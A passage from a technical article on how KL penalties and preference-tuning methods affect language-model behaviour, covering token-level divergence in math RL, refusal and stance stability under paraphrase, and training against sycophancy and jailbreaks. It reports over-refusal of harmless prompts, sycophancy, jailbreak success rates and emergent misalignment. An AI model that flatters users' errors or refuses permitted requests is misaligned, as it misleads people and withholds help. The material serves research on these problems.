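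More surprisingly, training only on function words such as "the" and "of" raised the safety score by 21 points. One explanation is that the word lists don't capture how some of these tokens function in context. For example, the researchers' rules leave a change from "The" to "I" out of the intent class, although "I" may be the start of "I cannot". Another is that any training towards the prompted copy changes parameters that also affect the model's other predictions. Either way, divergence at an apparently neutral token can be part of a change in meaning.

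### Sparse changes in mathematical reasoning

The most detailed study of this question, *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, March 2026), concerns mathematics. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program checked the answers. One version used DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with stricter limits on how much training could change the model.

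The team computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each trained model and the base model at every token of the trained model's responses to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. This measure averages the two models' KL divergences from an equal mixture of them, so it cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

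Most predictions can therefore stay the same without a KL penalty. The gap between 83% and 98% cannot be attributed to the penalty alone, because the two recipes also limit individual updates differently. The team isolated one of those limits on a 7-billion-parameter model. A tighter limit on how much an update could raise a token's probability left more positions unchanged but made the largest changes larger. Supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did.

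Divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose a little at the end. Common words and terms used in reasoning appeared often at high-divergence positions, while the unchanged positions were mostly digits and operators. However, the word alone did not reliably predict divergence. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the two models' predictions barely differed at most of its occurrences.

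Even where the two models differed substantially, training had mostly changed which of several plausible continuations the model ranked first. The trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Under DAPO, only about 5% of these top-ranked tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

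To test whether these few positions explain the improvement, the team had a main model write each response and let the other model choose the token wherever the two models' predictions diverged by more than a threshold. They also varied the maximum number of replacements.

The table shows how many replacements it took to bring the base model up to roughly the trained model's accuracy, or the trained model down to roughly the base model's. Accuracy is the average over 32 attempts at each problem. The counts exclude cases where both models would have written the same token.

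| Test | Main model | Tokens from | Share replaced | Number replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 3.86% | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 5% | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 1.53% | 13 | 5.3% | over 14% |
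| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 4.73% | 31 | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | DAPO | 6.47% | 230 | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 9.89% | 181 | 32% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, replacing 38 of the base model's tokens with tokens from the SimpleRL model tripled the base model's accuracy. The base model wrote the other 96% of the response. Replacing 29 of the SimpleRL model's tokens with base-model tokens removed the entire accuracy gain from training. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements rose, so no single token was responsible. The earliest replacements already made a measurable difference, because the rest of the response followed from them.

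Many of the replaced tokens would have looked interchangeable with their replacements to a human reader, yet enough of these substitutions led the model to a different answer. When a model reasons at length, early changes in wording can alter the meaning of its conclusion.

A model's behavior can therefore change a lot while the average divergence stays low. Suppose the KL divergence is 1 nat at each of the 38 replaced tokens and zero everywhere else. A response with 38 replacements at a rate of 3.86% has about 1,000 tokens, so the average is only 0.04 nats per token. A developer who looked at the total of 38 nats would notice that something had changed, but couldn't tell from either number that the accuracy had tripled.

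The Qwen team also tried to use these findings in training by giving more weight to tokens that the latest update had changed a lot. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving more weight to the tokens that had changed least raised it to 44.9%, so the experiment offers little support for concentrating training on high-divergence tokens.

All the swapping results concern mathematics, where a program can check the answer and one wrong step can ruin a solution. They do not show that a model's values depend on equally few tokens. The closest comparison is the result on refusal openings, where a few words in the aligned model's style made a base model's responses mostly safe. A similar test for stances would let a fine-tuned model replace a few tokens in its reference model's answers about the main street, then count how often those answers changed sides.

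### When the penalty holds back the tokens that matter

If a task depends on a few tokens, a uniform KL penalty may restrain the changes that training is meant to produce. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied this in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* with a small model that added numbers step by step. They trained it on numbers up to a certain length, then used reinforcement learning to teach it slightly longer ones. Most of its mistakes came at a few points where it treated a number as shorter than it was. It never recovered from these mistakes, and it was less certain at these points than elsewhere. The researchers call the tokens at these points critical tokens.

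With the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at a critical token often rose during training and then fell back to its starting value. Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalty at each position by the reference model's certainty there, raised to a chosen power. Certainty is 1 when the reference model gives all its probability to one token and 0 when it considers every token equally likely. With this change, a model that had learned to add seven-digit numbers learned to add eight-digit numbers much better than with the standard penalty. The model had only 85 million parameters and the task was narrow, so the result may not hold for large assistants.

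This weighting suits a developer who wants the model to find better answers, but it could make stances less stable. If a reference model is equally likely to write "help" and "hurt", its certainty is about 0.93 with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Raising that to the tenth power gives about 0.5, which halves the penalty. The penalty keeps its full strength where the reference model is fully certain. A KL penalty already protects stances least when the reference model's answers were divided, and weighting by certainty would reduce that protection further.

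## Whether trained behaviour survives rewording of the prompt

Training computes a KL penalty on a particular set of prompts, but users phrase their requests in many other ways. Researchers can test how widely a trained behaviour generalises by rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to answer that closing the main street to cars would hurt shops. If the training changed the model's disposition on that question, the model should give this answer whether the user writes about "closing the street to cars" or "banning cars from the street". If the answer depends on the phrasing, the training generalised narrowly.

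A changed answer can also result from random sampling. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, at a temperature of 1, answers to an average of 19.4% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance when only the random seed changed. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token.) At a temperature of 0, the figure was 7.8%. A paraphrase test therefore needs repeated answers to the original wording as a baseline.

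### Refusals

Rewording can defeat refusals. It can also cause them, and an average refusal rate may show neither effect.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each in its original form and in four other versions with the same intent. For most models, plain paraphrasing hardly changed the average rate of unsafe answers. GPT-4o-mini gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the originals and 7.3% of the paraphrases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 14.9% and 14.3%. The rate changed most for DeepSeek-V3, where it fell from 18.9% on the originals to 13.8% on the paraphrases.

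Individual requests were less stable. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. This range overstates the effect of plain rewording, because the other versions included translations and a more indirect framing. Sampling does not explain the changes from safe to unsafe. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the original requests five times at temperature 0 on two of the models, no request went from safe to unsafe, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording.

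The content of a request still mattered a lot. If the five versions had produced unsafe answers independently of one another, 26% to 58% of requests would have produced at least one. The actual range was 12% to 28%. Zhou and colleagues also tested 250 harmless prompts, and 6% to 18% of them went from answered to refused in at least one version. The models' refusals seem to depend partly on what a request is for and partly on its form, so the models answer some unsafe requests and refuse some harmless ones.

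Models that refuse equally often may differ in how consistently they refuse. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five rewordings of each of 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble risky ones. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. By the researchers' measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent with its treatment of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

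However, that measure is indirect. It compares a refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model answered, which may not be rewordings of the same request. The score rises as the model's word vectors and probabilities for the refused and answered prompts diverge, so it does not measure how often a rewording reversed a refusal.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of the instructions to an AI judge. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure moved the rate by an average of 10.8 percentage points across six models. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by using one judge with one set of questions throughout, and they checked its labels against a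 person's.

### Stated opinions

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, argued against trusting a single phrasing. They introduced each of the 62 propositions in the Political Compass Test with ten slightly different questions, for example asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Mistral 7B agreed with 14 of the propositions under some phrasings and disagreed with them under others, and GPT-3.5 did the same with 23. When the models wrote free text instead of choosing an option, the counts fell to 10 and 13. But both models stayed in the test's left-libertarian quadrant under every phrasing.

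Newer models look steadier. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, using three paraphrases for each issue. At least one paraphrase produced the opposite stance in 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, or 19%. GPT-5 and GPT-4o each reversed on one issue, while Mistral 7B reversed on 11. Eight of the nine models reversed on the Kashmir dispute, and none did on whether women should have equal rights.

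Even the 19% may be too high, because the models answered each paraphrase only once, at a temperature of 0.9. Suppose a model takes one stance in 90% of its answers and the opposite stance in 10%, whatever the wording. Three answers will then fail to agree 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³). Without repeated answers to the same paraphrase, a reader can't tell whether the rewording changed the model's stance or its answers would have varied anyway.

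Stability also depends on what the model is asked. GPT-3.5 was unstable on the Political Compass, but *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found it highly stable when researchers reworded a prompt asking how it would vote on parliamentary motions. Smaller models sometimes reversed individual votes, though their overall ideological positions stayed stable.

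The most recent evidence comes from Vasilyev's *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), in which five chatbot configurations, including Gemini Flash 3.6 and Claude Opus 5, scored 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 twice a day for a month. The two daily runs used identical prompts, and the order of the actions changed from day to day. Scores differed by only 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between runs on the same day, and Vasilyev attributes most of that increase to the new order. This is a weaker test than paraphrase because the text describing each action never changed, but it shows that current chatbots keep nearly the same judgements when an irrelevant feature of the prompt changes.

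### Training a model to be consistent

If wording has too much influence on a model, developers can train against it directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained only a request, and the other added a cue that the model should ignore, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer or text meant to defeat a refusal. The second prompt adds text instead of paraphrasing the request, but the aim is still for the model to respond to the request and not to what surrounds it.

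They compared two losses. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on output tokens. The initial model answers the clean prompt, and training then raises the probability of that answer y after the prompt with the cue:

$$L_{\mathrm{BCT}}=-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x_{\mathrm{cue}},y_{<t}),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(\cdot\mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

Averaged over the initial model's answers, this is a forward KL divergence plus a constant. The divergence measures how far the trained model with the cue is from the initial model without it.

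Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the numbers inside the network while it processes the prompt, before it has produced any answer:

$$L_{\mathrm{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\mathrm{cue}})-h_{\mathrm{init},t,l}(x_{\mathrm{clean}})\big\|^2$$

Here h is the vector of activations at token t and layer l. The clean activations come from the frozen initial model, so training changes only the activations for the prompt that contains the cue. The average covers all layers but only the ending that both prompts share, because matching every position led to divergent behaviour in early trials.

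The table gives results before training, after BCT and after ACT. The middle column is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model did not pick the wrong answer the user suggested. The last column is the share of disguised harmful requests from the ClearHarm test that the model fulfilled.

| Model | Resisted the user's wrong answer, % (before / BCT / ACT) | Fulfilled harmful requests, % (before / BCT / ACT) |
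|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.7 / 64.0 | 54.4 / 2.1 / 16.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 80.0 / 82.4 | 71.3 / 3.5 / 13.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 74.0 / 73.3 | 88.8 / 33.7 / 72.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 79.5 / 80.1 | 76.4 / 11.0 / 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 89.2 / 86.7 | 67.8 / 2.9 / 52.2 |

BCT and ACT did about equally well against sycophancy, and BCT did much better on harmful requests. But BCT also made Gemini more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. On one set of these, the share Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with BCT, but only to 95.2% with ACT. In the sycophancy experiments, neither method changed accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 2.5 points.

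BCT and ACT also changed the network differently. In the sycophancy tests on Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the model's answers to the paired prompts more alike but moved its activations for them further apart. ACT brought the activations closer together but barely lowered the BCT loss. Two models can therefore become equally resistant to a cue through different internal changes.

Consistency training copies a model's response to the clean prompt, so it could make the model consistently unsafe if that response is unsafe. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only harmful requests that the initial model refused in their clean form.

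Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, pursued the same goal with a per-token reverse KL divergence. The policy writes a response y to the prompt with the cue. A frozen copy of the initial model then scores the same tokens after the clean prompt, and training reduces the log-ratio

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x_{\mathrm{cue}},y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y_t\mid x_{\mathrm{clean}},y_{<t})$$

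This penalty differs from the ordinary one only in the prompt given to the reference model, but that change can reverse its effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model agrees with a false belief in 10% of its answers to a neutral question and in 40% when the user mentions holding the belief. The ordinary penalty is zero if the policy keeps both rates. Cutting the 40% to 10% would raise the penalty to at least 0.23 nats, so the penalty discourages the correction. If the reference model is given the neutral question instead, a policy that still agrees 40% of the time diverges from it by at least 0.31 nats. The penalty then encourages the correction, because the policy is closest to the reference when it ignores the user's stated belief.

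On held-out questions with the same kind of cue, three models adopted the user's error in an average of 15.4% of answers before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after the new method. Under attacks adapted to each trained model, about 12% and 4% of harmful requests succeeded on two Qwen models after BCT, compared with 0% and 1% after the new method. BCT for sycophancy also lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 15 to 35 points on three tests of general ability, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of the original scores.

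Han and colleagues credit the improvement to training on text the policy generates. But the direction of the KL divergence also changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Either way, a per-token penalty can make a model less sensitive to irrelevant parts of a prompt if developers choose a suitable prompt for the reference model.

### Whether the penalty is to blame

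When a model's refusals or opinions change under paraphrase, the trained behaviour has not generalised to every phrasing. This does not show that the model learned only wording, or that the KL penalty is the reason. The reference model may have been just as sensitive to phrasing, in which case the penalty preserved its behaviour, including the inconsistency. The studies of refusals and opinions described above tested finished models and did not compare them with their references. Narrow learning also occurs without a penalty, as when ordinary supervised fine-tuning concentrates safety training in the first few tokens of a response.

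To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers would have to train the same model on the same data with and without it, then test both versions and the reference model on paraphrases not used in training. The two versions would also have to behave alike on the original wording, since a penalty usually slows learning and the unpenalised model might otherwise look more robust only because it had learned more. For example, suppose 5% of the reference model's answers oppose closing a street, however the prompt is phrased, and 90% of both trained models' answers to the training prompts oppose it. If the figure for paraphrased prompts were 80% without the penalty and 60% with it, the penalty would have made the trained behaviour carry over less to new wording.

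In theory, a divergence penalty could make trained behaviour either less or more likely to survive rewording. A penalty applied to a separate set of ordinary prompts could keep the model's stance on paraphrased prompts close to the reference model's, even as its stance on the training prompts changed. But a penalty might also prevent the model from relying on accidental features of the training prompts, because it limits how far the model can move from the reference.

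No experiment of this kind appears to have been published. *Safety Instincts* (2025) comes closest. It repeated the same reinforcement learning for safety at several penalty weights, and the trained model resisted 99.7% of attacks at a weight of 0.0001, 99.1% at 0.001 and 93.6% at 0.01. Heavier penalties went with weaker protection, but the tests used attacks instead of plain paraphrases, and the reported weights do not include zero. With the lightest penalty, scores also fell by 5.6 points on a reasoning test and 3.7 on a coding test.

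*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) varied β in DPO and evaluated each model on 22,267 queries. Confident false answers became more common as β fell, reaching 7.6% at β = 0.05. The experiment did not test paraphrased prompts either, but it suggests that comparing models trained with different β values on such prompts would be practical.

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT, whose loss has no reference term, with DPO, which has an implicit one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO lowered resistance to users' wrong answers from 86.0% to 73.0%, while BCT raised it to 89.2%. On Gemma 2 2B, DPO scored higher, with 72.0% to BCT's 61.7%. Unlike BCT, DPO also trains the model away from a rejected response, so neither result can be attributed to the penalty.

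## Stances on political questions before and after preference tuning

Some preference-tuning methods compare the policy with a reference model and others do not, so measuring the same model's opinions before and after each kind of tuning might show what the penalty does. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO and DPO, which use a reference model, with SimPO (simple preference optimization), which does not. On ordinary preference data, all three usually changed stances less than the earlier supervised fine-tuning. When the data rewarded one side of each issue, DPO changed stances a great deal, and PPO did so from one starting point but not from others. SimPO changed them less than DPO despite having no reference model.

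### How the study measures stances

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues removed the purely factual ones and kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate change and the death penalty. One of the 550 questions is whether "we should close the gates and stop immigration".

Each model answered every question five times, in at most 256 tokens. GPT-4o classified each response as support, neutral or oppose. The label refers to the topic, not the proposal in the question, so a response that rejects closing the gates to immigrants counts as support for immigration. The researchers recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to each label and averaged these probabilities over all the responses on a topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Gemini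 2.5 Pro labelled 25,000 responses as a second check, and its labels matched GPT-4o's on 93% of them.

They describe changes with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's share during a stage of training:

$$M_s=v_{\text{after}}(s)-v_{\text{before}}(s)$$

Drift magnitude is the change during training in v(s), the average probability of stance s on a topic. If a model supports immigration in 40% of its responses before training and 55% afterwards, the drift magnitude for support is 0.15. Drift time is the fraction of training steps before v(s) comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.1 means most of the change happened in the first tenth of training.

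Averaging over 50 questions makes the result depend less on any one phrasing, but it can hide changes. If a model becomes more favourable to immigration on half the questions and less favourable by the same amount on the other half, the drift magnitude is zero.

### Supervised fine-tuning sets the stances

Bhatia and colleagues began with four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each on WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and chatbots, and another on Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated.

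The same base model acquired different stances from the two datasets. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's responses by 0.38, while Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and raised the supportive share by 0.15. On abortion, WildChat raised the neutral share by 0.73. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's shift toward neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the dataset's responses and tended to avoid taking sides. After training on WildChat, models often opened by saying that an AI has no personal opinions.

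The changes came early. Most drift times for WildChat were 0.09, about when the researchers saved their first checkpoint, so the changes may have been even faster.

No KL term penalised these changes, and the fine-tuned model then became the reference for PPO and DPO. A penalty at that stage therefore preserves the neutrality the model learned from WildChat rather than the base model's opinions.

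Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in much larger models in 2026. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared them with the production models, which also go through reinforcement learning. The two sets behaved very similarly in tests of harmful responses, excessive refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating on a coding task. The team warns against extending the result to other model families, and it did not test political stances.

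### Little change on ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues used UltraFeedback for preference tuning, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs of responses rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The table shows results for the smallest Llama model after SFT on WildChat. For each topic, the first row gives the change in each stance's share during SFT, and the other rows give the further change during each kind of preference tuning.

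| Topic | Training | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | SFT on WildChat | −0.30 | +0.73 | −0.43 |
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | SFT on WildChat | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.26 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
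| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | SFT on WildChat | −0.03 | +0.25 | −0.21 |
| Climate change | PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Climate change | SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

DPO made the model less neutral on immigration and climate change, mostly by increasing opposition, which rose by 0.10 on both topics. Support rose by only 0.02 and 0.01 respectively, so DPO would seem to preserve stances best if only support were measured. With PPO and SimPO, almost all of the lost neutrality became support. On abortion, DPO reduced neutrality more than either of the other methods.

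SimPO changed the support share more than PPO did on all three topics, as one would expect if the reference model was limiting PPO's changes. The comparison with DPO is less clear, because DPO reduced neutrality less than SimPO did on two topics and more on the third.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference tuning causes "minimal to no value drift". That is fair for abortion, where the changes are small compared with those from SFT. But it understates the drift on climate change, where SFT had raised the neutral share by 0.25 and SimPO then lowered it by 0.24. Even PPO, with its KL penalty, undid more than two-thirds of the rise.

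### Preferred and rejected responses often agree

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the content of the preference data. They searched these datasets for examples similar to their test questions and classified the stances in both responses of each pair. Preferred and rejected responses expressed nearly the same mix of stances and often differed only in style or tone. The researchers call the difference in stances between the two sets the value gap.

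When the two responses in a preference pair express similar values, the value gap is small, and training should change a model's opinions little, with or without a penalty. Suppose both responses say that closing the main street to cars would help shops, and raters prefer the one with clearer paragraphs. A model can learn from this pair to write clearer paragraphs, but not which view of the closure to take. So if its stances stay the same after training on such data, that is not evidence that a KL penalty preserved them.

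Even when the gap is small, a reward for wording can shift stances if wording and stance are correlated in the reference model. That may be why all three methods made the Llama model less neutral. UltraFeedback's raters scored helpfulness and instruction-following, and a response that declines to give an opinion may score poorly on both. This is a guess, since the study did not test why neutrality fell.

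### Data that rewards one side

To create a large value gap, Bhatia and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position on the topic and the other opposing it. They then trained some models with the supporting response always labelled as preferred, and others with the labels swapped. The text was the same in both cases, so any difference between the resulting models came from the labels.

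After SFT on WildChat, PPO barely changed the smallest Llama model's stance on immigration. The model's support share did not change when training rewarded support, and its oppose share rose by 0.08 when training rewarded opposition. The same shares rose by 0.53 and 0.46 under DPO, and by 0.15 and 0.02 under SimPO.

The next table averages the published results over all 11 topics. Each figure is the change in the share of responses that took the rewarded side.

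| Starting model | Rewarded side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen 3 4B after WildChat | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Model after Alpaca | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Model after Alpaca | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

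The last two rows do not name a model because the paper reports exactly the same drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca. One of the two tables is probably a misprint, so these rows should count as a single result, and it is unclear which model produced it.

DPO changed stances far more than SimPO, even though DPO has a reference model and SimPO does not. Its effect on the Llama model was extreme on some topics. On abortion, the support share rose by 0.84 in one version of the training, and the oppose share rose by 0.90 in the other. The model's general ability hardly changed, with an MMLU score of 54% before this training and about 55% after either version. A developer who checked only that score would have missed the shift in stances.

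#### Why PPO sometimes moved

Bhatia and colleagues say that PPO largely preserves the values learned during SFT, probably because of its KL penalty. The results fit that description after SFT on WildChat but not after SFT on Alpaca. When training rewarded opposition in the Alpaca model, PPO raised the oppose share by 0.37 on immigration, 0.42 on climate change and 0.54 on economic and social policy. It moved the model further than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics.

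The listed PPO settings use the same penalty weight, 0.05, so the weight alone cannot explain why the starting point mattered so much. It is also too low to stop a consistent reward from changing a stance. If the reward model scored one side one point higher than the other, the optimal policy for the objective would multiply that side's odds by exp(20), or about 485 million.

Another possible explanation is that PPO learns only from responses the policy writes. After training on WildChat, the Llama model must have been neutral on abortion in at least 86% of its responses, since DPO later lowered that share by 86 percentage points. The model would rarely have taken either side during PPO, so there were few chances to reward one side over the other. Models trained on Alpaca took sides more often. DPO and SimPO train on the supplied pairs, regardless of what the policy would have written.

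#### Does DPO favour existing opinions?

According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO amplifies stances that the SFT model already favours and only partly shifts the others. That fits Qwen's results on immigration, where support rose by 0.56 when DPO rewarded support, but opposition rose by only 0.16 when DPO rewarded opposition. Llama's results on the death penalty do not fit, because opposition rose by 0.81 when rewarded and support by 0.30.

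They suggest that DPO's gradient is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred response a high probability. But at the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss gives every pair the same weight.

A simpler reason for partial shifts is that the same change in odds affects common and rare stances differently. If training multiplies the odds of a stance by 10, a stance that began at 30% rises to 81%, while one that began at 2% rises to only 17%.

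### SimPO removes more than the reference model

The difference between DPO and SimPO cannot be put down to the reference model alone. SimPO's loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and |y| is the length of a response in tokens. DPO uses the log-ratio between policy and reference where SimPO uses the policy's average log-probability per token. SimPO also adds a margin, γ, by which the preferred response should beat the rejected one. Its β scales the difference between the two responses and does not set a cost for leaving the SFT model.

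*AlphaDPO* (2024) shows that SimPO can be read as a form of DPO whose reference model gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. The reference's average log-probability per token is then −log V for any response, so this term cancels when the loss compares two responses. A uniform reference contains no political opinions for training to preserve.

SimPO's other changes also affect its results. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), who introduced the method in *SimPO*, tested a Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a stronger model. When they removed the division by length, the win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the responses became long and repetitive. Setting the margin to zero instead lowered the win rate from 21.5% to 16.8%.

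Meng and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between SimPO-trained models and their starting models, and found it fairly small even though nothing penalised it. They credit a small learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of language models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, so a low rate can keep a model near its starting point even without a reference model in the loss.

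The difference in learning rates is a serious problem for the comparison in *Value Drifts*. Bhatia and colleagues trained DPO at a rate of 0.00001, which is 20 times the 0.0000005 they used for PPO and SimPO. The size of the updates may therefore explain why DPO produced large changes and SimPO small ones, regardless of the reference model's effect. PPO and SimPO had the same rate, but they differ in more than the reference model, because PPO also uses a separate reward model and trains on responses generated by the model being trained.

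### Changing only the penalty weight

Changing the penalty weight within one method is a better test because the data, starting model and algorithm stay the same. Bhatia and colleagues did this for PPO with the Llama model trained on WildChat, and plotted the support share for abortion, immigration and climate change. A large weight kept stances close to the reference model's, and a smaller one allowed larger changes. This is the study's most direct evidence that the KL penalty restrains stances as well as wording, though it covers only one model and three topics.

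They also varied SimPO's margin γ and DPO's β. The changes in stance stayed about the same across values of γ. For DPO, they write that a smaller β led to smaller changes because the model stayed closer to its reference. This is puzzling because, in DPO's usual derivation, a smaller β weakens the penalty for departing from the reference, and Meng and colleagues found that raising β lowered the measured divergence. The sentence may be a slip, or training may have behaved unexpectedly, but the description doesn't make clear which.

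A cleaner way to study the reference model is to remove it from DPO and change nothing else. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) did this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They proved that the resulting loss corresponds to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy, which discourages the policy from becoming too certain but doesn't pull it towards the SFT model. With β tuned for each version, ordinary DPO scored 16.3 on AlpacaEval 2, while the version without a reference scored 12.8 and produced responses about twice as long.

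Liu and colleagues also weakened the constraint in ordinary DPO by lowering β. The score rose from 14.0 at β = 0.1 to 16.3 at β = 0.01, then fell to 12.4 at β = 0.005. As β fell, the probabilities of a small group of tokens changed by very large factors. Among common tokens, the one that ends a response lost the most probability, which is consistent with the longer responses. They conclude that constraining the whole response does not prevent extreme changes at individual tokens.

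These experiments isolate the reference model's effect much better than a comparison with SimPO does, but they measure the quality and length of responses, not their stances. Running the same models on the 550 questions would measure stances too. It would also help to give every method the same learning rate, or to compare checkpoints that had learned the preferences equally well.

### What a stance leaves out

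Bhatia and colleagues define a value as the position behind a model's responses, and use stances as a measurable substitute. They acknowledge that this loses detail. A response that opposes immigration for economic reasons gets the same label as one that opposes it for cultural reasons, although the two express different priorities.

The sample responses show how a model's reasons can change while its answer stays the same. Asked about closing the gates to immigration, the Qwen model rejected the idea at all three stages of training. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it said immigration brings diversity and enriches culture. After PPO training that rewarded support for immigration, it recommended giving priority to people with strong ties to the community who were likely to contribute to society. After SimPO, it called for better screening and border control. Each response is a single sample,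 so the differences may reflect chance, but a three-way label could count all three as support.

The labels also depend on how the researchers name a topic. For "family and relationship values", the opposing responses in the synthetic data defended traditional families, but GPT-4o judged whether a response supported "family and relationship values", and a defence of traditional families could easily count as support. When DPO training rewarded the opposing side, the Llama model's support share rose by 0.18 and its oppose share by 0.20. Some of that apparent disagreement may come from the labelling rather than the model.

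## Narrow fine-tuning that changes the whole persona

The one-sided training data in *Value Drifts* covered the same issues as the test questions. Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers on subjects that its training data never mentions. In emergent misalignment, a model learns one harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code, and then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. A KL penalty greatly reduces this effect, even when training computes the penalty only on the harmful examples. But the penalty also weakens the trained behavior, and in one experiment it stopped a model from learning a harmless task.

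### Emergent misalignment and persona vectors

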